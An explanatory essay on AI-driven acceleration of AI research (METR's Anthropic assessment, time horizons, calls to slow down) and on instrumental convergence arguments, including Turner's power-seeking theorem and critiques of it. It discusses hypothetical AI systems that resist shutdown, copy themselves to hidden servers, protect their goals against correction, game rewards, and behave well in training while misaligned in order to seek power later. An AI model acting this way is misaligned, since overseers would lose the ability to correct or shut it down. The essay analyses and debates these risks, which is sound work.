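The most detailed outside evidence on the pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit, took no payment from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team amounted to two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. The team also saw test scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, the computing power used in training and spending on running AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

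METR's main measurement used AECI, an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If they had been gaining 10 points a year, they would now gain 19. The data include three internal models better than any the public has seen, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out. ("RSI" is short for recursive self-improvement.)

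From this and other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as fixing a program until it passes its tests.

METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect on their own work, with users of the best internal model saying it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff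 put little effort into them and one person's productivity is not the whole company's. Both figures could be right, since by Amdahl's law, doing 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest at the old speed would only double the overall pace.

The estimate depends on the method. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the index in other ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look faster. The index may also exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much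 of the speed-up to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. If he is right, publishing it would have worsened the problem METR was investigating. Even so, the public has to trust METR on a question that matters to regulators and to anyone buying Anthropic's shares.

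The disclosure was also late. Anthropic has a safety threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and it planned to have stronger security and internal monitoring by then. In August it said publicly that the speed-up was still below that point. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the risk report that METR read, where it allowed that it might already have passed the threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the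 July models was low but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. The public learned of this only when METR published its review on 5 November.

### How long a task AI can complete

An index score is hard to picture, so METR also expresses ability in human working time. It introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers measure how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. They give the same tasks to a model and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model that nearly always finishes ten-minute jobs, finishes half of the eight-hour jobs and rarely finishes week-long ones has a horizon of eight hours. A longer horizon means that the model can do harder work. It doesn't directly measure how fast the model works, and the model may need only a few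 minutes for an eight-hour job.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. Earlier in 2026, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* had found the same pace, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using much of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but METR's November figure shows no sign of one.

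The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so if the estimate were 27 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

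Doublings of the time horizon also do not all represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models are now well past this easier range.

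Everyday research is messier than a test, and AI seems to do worse at it than test scores suggest. Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, whereas extrapolating from test scores gives lengths 41 and 33 times greater. Both sets of estimates require 80% success, which gives shorter lengths than a lower threshold would. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) nevertheless shows rapid improvement on real work. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

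### A law that takes 18 months

Suppose a parliament begins work on an AI law today and passes it in 18 months. If the horizon of AI models kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. A horizon of 27 hours at the start would grow to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work, by the time the law passed.

| Time to pass the law | Doublings | Growth in horizon | Horizon at the end |
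|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3 times | 2 working weeks |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times | 7 working weeks |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times | 22 working weeks |
| 36 months | 10 | 1,024 times | 13 working years |

At the pace before 2024, 18 months would have brought only about a fivefold increase. The last row in particular is arithmetic and not a forecast, since nobody has tested AI on tasks that take a person 13 years. If the estimated doubling time is off by 10%, the growth factor over 18 months could be as low as 23 or as high as 47.

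How much this harms the law depends on how its drafters write it. If they required safety tests only for models with a horizon above 40 hours, the best models would exceed that threshold after about two months, and ordinary ones would follow long before the law took effect. A duty to test every new model before release would not go out of date this way. The exchange in Chicago similarly decided in advance what would trigger a pause. But drafters can set rules in advance only for dangers they foresee.

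Karnofsky (2025) describes the resulting dilemma in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*: it is hard to regulate risks that do not exist yet, but waiting until researchers understand them well could mean waiting until the danger is too great. Experts who only have to describe the technology also struggle to keep up. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and was meant to be annual, but its leaders issued an early update that autumn. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could no longer capture the pace.

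### From fast change to loss of control

AI Impacts' argument from speed has four premises. The first is that advancing AI may tend to produce very rapid changes in AI itself, other technologies and society. METR's findings support the part about AI, but they don't measure progress in medicine, weapons or government.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The number of human researchers grows slowly, while the amount of research AI can do grows many times faster. Once AI contributes as much as people do, total research effort could grow at something like the AI rate. If political events also sped up tenfold, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, though its leaders would have thought no faster than they did. METR's *Forecasting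 the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* likewise cites economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected AI's effects on society to take decades. They distinguished between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and people's adoption of those products. Adoption depends on how quickly organisations can change. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Caution and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes can kill people, as in hospitals.

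Evidence from 2026 supports each side on a different point. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Inside AI companies, however, adoption has been extremely fast. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. These companies make the AI themselves and need no new buildings to use it. Slow adoption elsewhere also gives limited protection, since a criminal who uses AI at once can still attack a hospital that waits ten years to adopt it.

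The next premise is that faster change leaves people with less control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random. They have to either notice a problem while it is small and change course, or foresee it and prepare. This is the response-time condition applied to a whole society, and it is the best supported of the four premises. Preparation can relax the condition, as the trading pause did, but it also takes time.

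AI Impacts argues that events could move so fast that people play a negligible part in them. That would be a much bigger change than a doubling in the pace of research. Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. People could still lose much of their influence without deciding to give it up. For example, a manager who approves 500 changes a day can't have thought about many of them.

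The final premise is that the future is likely to be bad by human standards if people do not continually help to choose it. Speed alone doesn't establish this. If AI systems made most decisions quickly, but were competent and had the goals people meant them to have, the results might be good. The premise needs another reason to expect harm, such as a misspecified objective, an independent goal, or competition that forces everyone to accept results nobody wants.

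### Five counterarguments

One of the five counterarguments that AI Impacts itself lists is that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies do. METR's evidence weakens this objection for AI research, where the acceleration is large even if it is closer to 1.4 than 2. The objection still stands for progress in general, because one company's results over a single year can't show that AI will do more for science than electricity or computers did.

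Deliberate steering may also matter less to the survival of civilisation than people think. Nobody planned most of the habits and institutions that keep societies going. This objection is more convincing for gradual changes, where millions of small adjustments can replace a plan, than for emergencies. When Petrov correctly judged the 1983 missile warning to be a false alarm, his decision may have mattered a great deal, and a faster process might have left him no time to make it.

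A stronger counterargument is that AI will also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, but people could still end up with less time to spare if only part of the response speeds up. Suppose they have 20 months to deal with a new danger and need 12, three for analysis and nine for negotiation and lawmaking, which leaves eight to spare. If AI makes the danger arrive twice as fast and the analysis ten times as fast, they have 10 months and need 9.3. Their margin shrinks to about three weeks, even though AI sped up the analysis far more than the danger. To keep the old margin, they would also have to negotiate and legislate much faster.

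Even the analysis may not speed up that much, because designing tests is a large part of detecting dangerous behaviour, and the models METR tried did it poorly. Writing code that passes an existing test is easier to automate, because a computer can mark the result. If that difference lasts, companies' ability to build models will improve faster than their ability to check them.

Some people rightly object that anyone predicting an event as rare as the destruction of humanity should face a high burden of proof. A faster research cycle does not come close to meeting that burden. The prediction needs a separate explanation of what would kill people or remove them from power, and why nobody would stop it. Predicting a smaller catastrophe requires less proof, as does claiming that people are losing time they would want to have.

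Finally, the argument seems to apply to many technologies, and it is not clear that it distinguishes the dangerous ones from the rest. Smartphones spread across most of the world in little more than a decade, and laws on privacy and children's safety lagged behind them. This caused real harm but did not threaten human survival. The objection is strongest against the claim that speed is dangerous in itself. Explaining why AI might be worse than smartphones requires a different argument, about what AI systems could do or how people could use them.

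### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, while METR was still working inside his company, Dario Amodei urged AI developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that he warned a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He wrote this days after two former Anthropic safety researchers publicly raised concerns, and after a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents.

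OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use, so a slowdown could cost it money. Anthropic had interests on both sides, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and a shared slowdown would keep rivals from overtaking it. It had also about doubled its own pace, which seems inconsistent with its advice. A company may believe in a shared slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone, but outsiders can't easily distinguish it from one that doesn't intend to slow down at all.

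METR's findings prompted more urgent calls in November. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wanted developers to pause until alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and security were in a much better state. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reported that Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. These are individual judgements about a subject with no track record, and METR's own conclusions were much more cautious. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in the result.

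Amodei wants a slowdown to give companies time to build safeguards, and Christiano wants it to give them time to solve alignment and security problems. Companies can also put more people on such work without slowing down. OpenAI's documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. At METR's rate, the time horizon would have grown nearly fivefold in eight months. The comparison is rough because working weeks and time horizons measure different things, but it suggests that hiring alone will not make safety work grow as fast as AI capabilities.

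### What a slower pace would fix

Rodriguez warns that each faster cycle leaves less time to check a model before it starts work on the next. Suppose a company trains a model with a wrong goal, and its testers need four months to find the fault. If the company replaces its models every eight months, it can correct the fault before building the next model. If it replaces them every three months, the faulty model will have helped build its successor before the testers find the fault, and may have passed it on.

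Speed mainly determines whether people correct a model's wrong goals in time. The same schedule would do no harm if the model had no fault, and a slower one would help only if the testers had a method that could find the fault or somebody used the extra months to invent one.

In cases of misuse, AI systems may do exactly what their users intend. If a new model can find weaknesses in hospital software, its release starts a race between criminals who exploit the weaknesses and technicians who repair them. Slower releases would give the technicians a head start if the developer warned them and they used the extra time to make repairs. Otherwise, the delay would only postpone the attack.

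Fast progress comes closest to being a danger in itself when institutions are not ready for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of challenges includes new weapons of mass destruction and governments that use AI to make themselves impossible to remove. Both could arise even if AI systems faithfully obey their owners. A parliament that could handle either problem in ten years might fail to handle both, along with several others, in one year. Fixing the models' goals would not make the parliament act faster. The weapon or the dictator would still be the source of the harm, but more time could allow institutions to prevent it.

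Testers may be unable to find or fix some faults even with plenty of time. Four months is enough for the testers in the example because the fault doesn't change while they look for it. If the model had a reason to hide the fault, or to keep anyone from changing its goal, the work might take eight months, or no amount of time might be enough.

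## Why a machine without emotions might still seek resources

A faulty AI model is much harder to correct if it has a reason to hide the fault or to keep its testers from changing it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost any capable machine with a goal would have such reasons. He used the example of a chess-playing robot because chess seems harmless. Unless its designers were very careful, he warned, the robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety".

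### The chess robot's reasons

Suppose the robot plays ten games of chess a day and its owner plans to turn it off in a week. If it cooperates, it will play 70 more games. If it copies itself to a hidden server, it might run for ten years and play 36,500. Even if this plan has only a 1% chance of working and failure means immediate shutdown, it yields 365 games on average, more than five times as many as cooperating. The calculation includes no fear of death, and it leaves out what the owner wants because the robot's goal is only about chess.

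In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to one step: a robot that wants to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to his friends, though adults at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

The robot would seek resources for the same reason. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro pointed out that it needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Copies of itself in several places would let it keep playing chess if an accident destroyed one of them. Unlike a miser, who wants money even when he has no plans to spend it, the robot would seek money only if it could improve its chess.

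A robot built to play chess might also protect itself, but only as a means to playing chess. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from a website that explained ideas in AI safety, compares such subgoals to a chess engine's pawns. The engine usually protects its pawns, so it might seem to have a drive to do so, but it will sacrifice one whenever that makes checkmate more likely. The robot would similarly give up its own existence if that led to more or better games.

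Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the search space its makers defined. The program searches only among chess moves, so it can't choose to guard its plug or hire a tutor. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's robot needs a much wider search space, one that includes actions affecting plugs, servers and money.

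Arbital notes that a program won't recognize extra computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it does better with more, although trial and error could teach it to seek more anyway. The article judged that no machine-learning system of 2016 was close to this. An AI agent that runs commands on its operator's computers is much closer, because its possible actions include starting programs, copying files and spending money.

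### Bostrom's five subgoals

Omohundro used chess only as an example. In 2012 Nick Bostrom refined the general argument into the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, certain subgoals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

He named five such subgoals. Suppose a machine's final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible:

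- **Self-preservation.** The machine calculates nothing after somebody destroys it.
- **Keeping its goal.** If its owners make it want to forecast the weather instead, it will stop working on pi.
- **Better thinking.** A cleverer machine may find a quicker method.
- **Better technology.** More efficient chips produce more digits from the same electricity.
- **Resources.** More chips and more electricity produce more digits.

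If the goal were to cure a disease, all five would still help. A machine doesn't need a selfish or strange goal to seek resources. Arbital compares machines with the goals of making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a button pressed for as long as possible, and building a happy civilisation across the galaxy. Each could use more matter and energy to achieve its goal.

An agent with a modest goal might still seek more resources. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop unless checking has a downside or it has something better to do.

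Bostrom also listed exceptions. An agent with access to reliable experts may not need to become cleverer itself, and one that arrives after its rivals have claimed everything may have nothing left to acquire. Arbital adds that a subgoal has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. For example, a traveller going to San Francisco has no reason to buy a $20,000 plane ticket when a $400 one would also get them there.

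Neither Omohundro's robot nor Bostrom's list shows how wide the "wide range" of goals is. Alex Turner complained that Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, in their 2019 argument over a coffee-fetching robot, never asked how likely it was that seeking power would be the best strategy. He and several other researchers then tried to answer that question mathematically.

### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) used Markov decision processes, the kind of model Russell had used for his coffee robot. Andrew Critch, a co-author, gave no reason why the very fast minds in his thought experiment would want people's carbon.

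In the model, a *state* is a complete description of the situation. An *action* moves the agent from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A *reward function* gives every state a number, the reward the agent collects for each time step it spends there. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the agent the most reward. A discount rate, *γ* (gamma), between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

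Turner and colleagues kept the map of states and actions fixed and varied the rewards. This let them ask what optimal agents tend to do in a given world when nobody knows their goals.

They defined the power of a state as the average value an optimal agent could achieve from there, taken over many possible reward functions:

*POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)].*

*V\*(s)* is the maximum total discounted reward that an agent starting in state *s* can collect. The formula subtracts *R(s)*, the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can't control it. The factor in front converts the total into a per-step figure. By this definition, an agent in a locked cell has little power, even though a few agents might like being there.

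Suppose a robot has two actions. If it shuts down, it stays off forever. If it stays on, it enters a hallway that leads to a library, a workshop and a garden, and it can settle permanently in any one of them. Its goal is unknown, so we draw the reward for each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The power of being off is 0.5, the average of a single draw. The power of the hallway is 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws, because the robot can choose the place with the highest reward.

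If the robot is patient enough to care only about where it ends up, shutting down is best when the off state has the highest reward of the four possible endings. Each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is best a quarter of the time and staying on is best the other three quarters. These probabilities are the same for any continuous reward distribution, not just a uniform one between 0 and 1, as long as the four rewards are drawn from it independently.

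The advantage grows with the number of endings the robot can reach by staying on:

| Endings reachable by staying on | Probability that staying on is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 999 | 99.9% |

When Turner and colleagues say that an action is best under *most* reward functions, they don't assume that anyone draws rewards at random. Instead, they count how many rearrangements of any given set of rewards make each action best. For example, four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. The off state gets the 9 in six of these, and staying on is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that if the options behind one action contain a copy of the options behind another, the first action is best in at least as many rearrangements as the second, whatever the rewards. Here any one of the rooms could serve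 as the copy of the off state, which leaves two more rooms as extra options.

The result also applies to the video game *Pac-Man*. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of lasting outcomes. For most reward functions, the best long-run strategy is therefore to avoid the ghost, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's usual score.

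The result does not depend on computing speed. The probability in the robot example would be 3/4 whether a step lasted a microsecond or a year. The discount rate describes how much the robot cares about later steps, not how quickly it completes them. A fast robot might be harder to stop, because it could reach the library before anyone could touch its switch, but it would have no more reason to avoid the switch than a slow one. The robot does not need emotions either, only rewards and a good way of pursuing them.

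### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation, and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They expected their main conclusions to hold more generally but hadn't proved it.

The step from avoiding shutdown to harming people is also a conjecture. The robot in the hallway, for example, takes nothing from anybody by choosing the garden. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" suggests that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but it gives no formal account yet of whether, when or why seeking power would disempower other agents.

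Counting reward functions also gives every rearrangement equal weight, whereas developers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that it may still be hard to find rewards that create no harmful incentive to seek power.

### Carlsmith's six steps

An argument for catastrophe therefore needs several claims that the theorem does not supply. Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set them out in six steps. He argued that by 2070:

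1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Agents with the intended goals will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

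"Powerful" here means better than the best humans at some tasks that give real influence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists scientific research, military strategy and persuasion as examples.

Carlsmith gave each step a probability that assumed the earlier steps were true. If every step had an 80% chance, the chance that all six were true would be 26%. At 50% each, it would be less than 2%. Small disagreements about the steps therefore produce a large disagreement about the conclusion. Carlsmith warned that his numbers were subjective estimates for loosely defined claims.

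AI Impacts names Carlsmith as a proponent of the argument from speed, but his six steps depend little on speed and would lead to the same outcome if they took 40 years. He wrote that he was less focused than some others on a very rapid escalation in AI capabilities or on self-improving AI systems.

### Useful, pursued, or pursued at any cost

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that Carlsmith's third and fourth steps depend on a much stronger version of instrumental convergence than anyone has established. He separates three claims:

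- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad finds money useful and hopes his employer will pay him every month. But he wouldn't necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money, few commit serious crimes for it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. So showing that power is useful to AI systems gives little evidence of how far they would go to get it.

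Some writers close the gap by arguing that developers will build badly misaligned systems. Thorstad accepts that training often goes wrong. Researchers rewarded one agent for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value keys for their own sake and collected them instead of opening the chests. But these were simple systems, and their mistakes were far from the kind that would make an agent willing to disempower humanity. Misalignment can also be minor, as it would be in an AI system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

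Thorstad thinks language models are less likely to take instructions so literally. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that gives tumours to every living person so that it can test treatments and cure cancer quickly. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this if curing cancer quickly were its only aim. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows it understood what was wrong with the plan, but describing the right choice is easier than making it throughout a long task. As Amodei pointed out, AI systems have behaved badly in tests despite their training.

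Thorstad's demand that *many* agents pursue power to a catastrophic degree is also stronger than Carlsmith's fourth step, which requires only some. One sufficiently powerful agent might cause a catastrophe. But anyone who defends the argument by relying on a few exceptional agents can no longer claim that almost any goal leads to catastrophe, and must explain where those agents would come from.

### Three objections to the theorem

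Thorstad argues that the theorem, even if correct, does not show that an agent would want to disempower humanity. An agent with that aim would have a reason to avoid shutdown, but agents may also avoid shutdown for other reasons. Power in Turner's sense only means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent might seek it to help people or save whales.

He also questions how the theorem counts options. Suppose the robot's designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a set of connected rooms that the robot can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has nine rooms and the outside world still has three, the same calculation makes Dreamland best with probability 9/12. The chance that the robot stays in the outside world falls from 75% to 25%, although the designers haven't really made it any safer.

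The obvious answer is that a sensible robot would see the nine rooms as nearly identical and value them alike. Thorstad sympathises with this answer, but it means abandoning the assumption that the counting argument depends on. The robot's preferences would then depend on what it cares about, not on how many rooms are counted.

Dreamland weakens Omohundro's argument less, because that argument begins with a particular goal. A chess robot would stay out of Dreamland because it would play no chess there, however many rooms it had. We can see this without counting reward functions. But the argument now applies only to goals that a system can pursue better outside Dreamland, and somebody has to show that the system has such a goal.

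Thorstad's last objection is that we can't infer an actual agent's likely behaviour from the votes. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would create many more rearrangements in which he commits a crime, without making him any more dangerous. Developers don't assign a system's values by shuffling numbers, so the share of rearrangements that favour staying on isn't the probability that a trained system will prefer to stay on.

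### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow concedes more to defenders of instrumental convergence than Thorstad does. He assumes that a superintelligent agent called Sia has randomly chosen desires, and asks what she would be likely to do. He concludes that she need not favour survival or acquiring resources.

Sia might want only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible. Inventing new technology or hoarding resources would delay the milk, so it would be irrational. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but trying to become a billionaire would take time and might fail, so he doesn't try.

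His central result is that, if Sia's desires are random, she is as likely to prefer the first of any two plans as the second. For example, she is as likely to prefer leaving a power station alone as seizing it.

Gallow's claim and Turner's theorem can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In the hallway example, the robot is as likely to prefer being off to being in the library as the reverse, and the same goes for the workshop and the garden. The probability of 3/4 comes from grouping the three rooms, because they all require the same first action. Gallow compares complete plans, while Turner asks which first action keeps the best ending available.

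Gallow finds a similar tendency in sequences of choices. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are 100 prizes and her desires are random, today's is her favourite only 1% of the time, so she will almost always wait. Gallow also finds that Sia tends to favour actions with predictable results and, in many simple cases, to keep her present desires.

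The second of these, the tendency to keep one's current desires, affects whether people could correct a faulty AI system. Suppose Sia can either keep her current desires and choose between two outcomes, or accept new desires that will make her choose the first outcome. If the values she places on the three possible results are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, keeping her desires is best with probability 2/3. Gallow calls this tendency the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and accepts that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires.

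A preference for more choices can lead Sia to risk her life rather than protect it. Gallow offers her a game in which she can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she faces the same choice again. Playing gives her more possible choices later but makes her less likely to be alive to make them. With up to ten rounds, she has 11 possible plans, and ten of them begin with playing. If she were equally likely to pick any plan, she would risk her life in the first round with probability 10/11.

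He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Similarly, Sia might be very unlikely to exterminate humanity, even if that is more likely than Sia taking up gardening.

### The actions missing from the models

Gallow posted a draft on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, and one reader thought he had left out what he was supposed to test. Resources are useful because an agent can acquire them now and use them later for whatever it wants. A model in which agents cannot do this cannot show whether they would choose to.

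The reader proposed a richer example, which would run for a million steps in a world described by 1,000 numbers. An agent would have random preferences about those numbers. Some of its actions would change the numbers slightly. Others would gather resources, develop technology or improve its predictions, any of which would give it more control later. The reader thought it clear that most agents would spend the early steps gaining control.

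Gallow replied that his result already covered every pair of plans in such a world. He saw two opposing biases. Actions that gain control open up more plans, which makes Sia more likely to take them, but they also make the future less predictable, which makes her less likely to. He said he had "no idea" which bias was stronger.

The reader's model is closer to Omohundro's robot, which wants money because it can turn money into better chess. The prediction is plausible, but neither the reader nor Omohundro calculated the result from a model. Gallow's work and the hallway calculation both assume that how much an agent likes one outcome is no evidence of how much it likes others. A second reader questioned this assumption because real outcomes share features. An agent that likes one outcome because it involves a lot of chess will probably like others for the same reason, and chess in any of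 them requires a working machine.

### Goals that survive training

Developers choose the goals they train AI systems towards, so the theorem is of limited use if it holds only for random goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends it to agents that have learned from rewards. The paper considers an agent that meets a new situation after training and must choose between shutting down and carrying on.

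If an agent never encountered shutdown in training, many different goals could explain its good performance equally well, including some that favour shutdown and some that don't. Krakovna and Kramar showed that one can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, without changing the rewards it received in training.

The swap favours carrying on, because the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once. Suppose one goal gives 20 for shutting down and 1 for each step in a certain room. With a discount rate of 0.9, staying in the room for ever is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, staying is worth 200 and shutdown is worth 1, so the agent carries on. If the first goal had offered only 5 for shutdown, the agent would have carried on both before and after the swap. With a high enough discount rate, the agent therefore tends to carry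 on rather than shut down across the goals that fit the training.

This answers part of Thorstad's objection about shuffled values. The swap now represents a real gap in what the training could teach, rather than an accident of birth that might have turned a kind philosopher into a robber. But the result doesn't show that an agent is equally likely to learn every goal that fits its training, and Thorstad expects systems trained on vast amounts of human writing to fill such gaps much as people do. So the dispute is about how well training carries over to new situations, which a theorem about rewards cannot settle.

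*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how good results in training could be misleading. A system with broad, misaligned goals might behave well while it expects its supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the misaligned goals behind it. Once the system recognised that training was over, it would seek power more openly. The argument depends on the system already having such goals and being able to tell training from real use.

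### The assumptions that carry the argument

An impatient robot has much less reason to avoid its off switch. In the hallway example, the robot must pass through the hallway before it reaches a room, so its patience matters. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that staying on is best is

*1/2 + γ/4.*

If the robot cares only about the next step (*γ* = 0), the probability is 50%, because it is comparing one unknown reward with another. The probability is 62.5% at *γ* = 0.5 and 72.5% at *γ* = 0.9, and it approaches 75% as the robot becomes completely patient. Bostrom set the same condition when he limited his argument for self-preservation to goals that extend some way into the future. An agent that wants to keep a city supplied with milk for a century has more use for a power station, and more time to acquire one, than an agent that wants to deliver a single quart.

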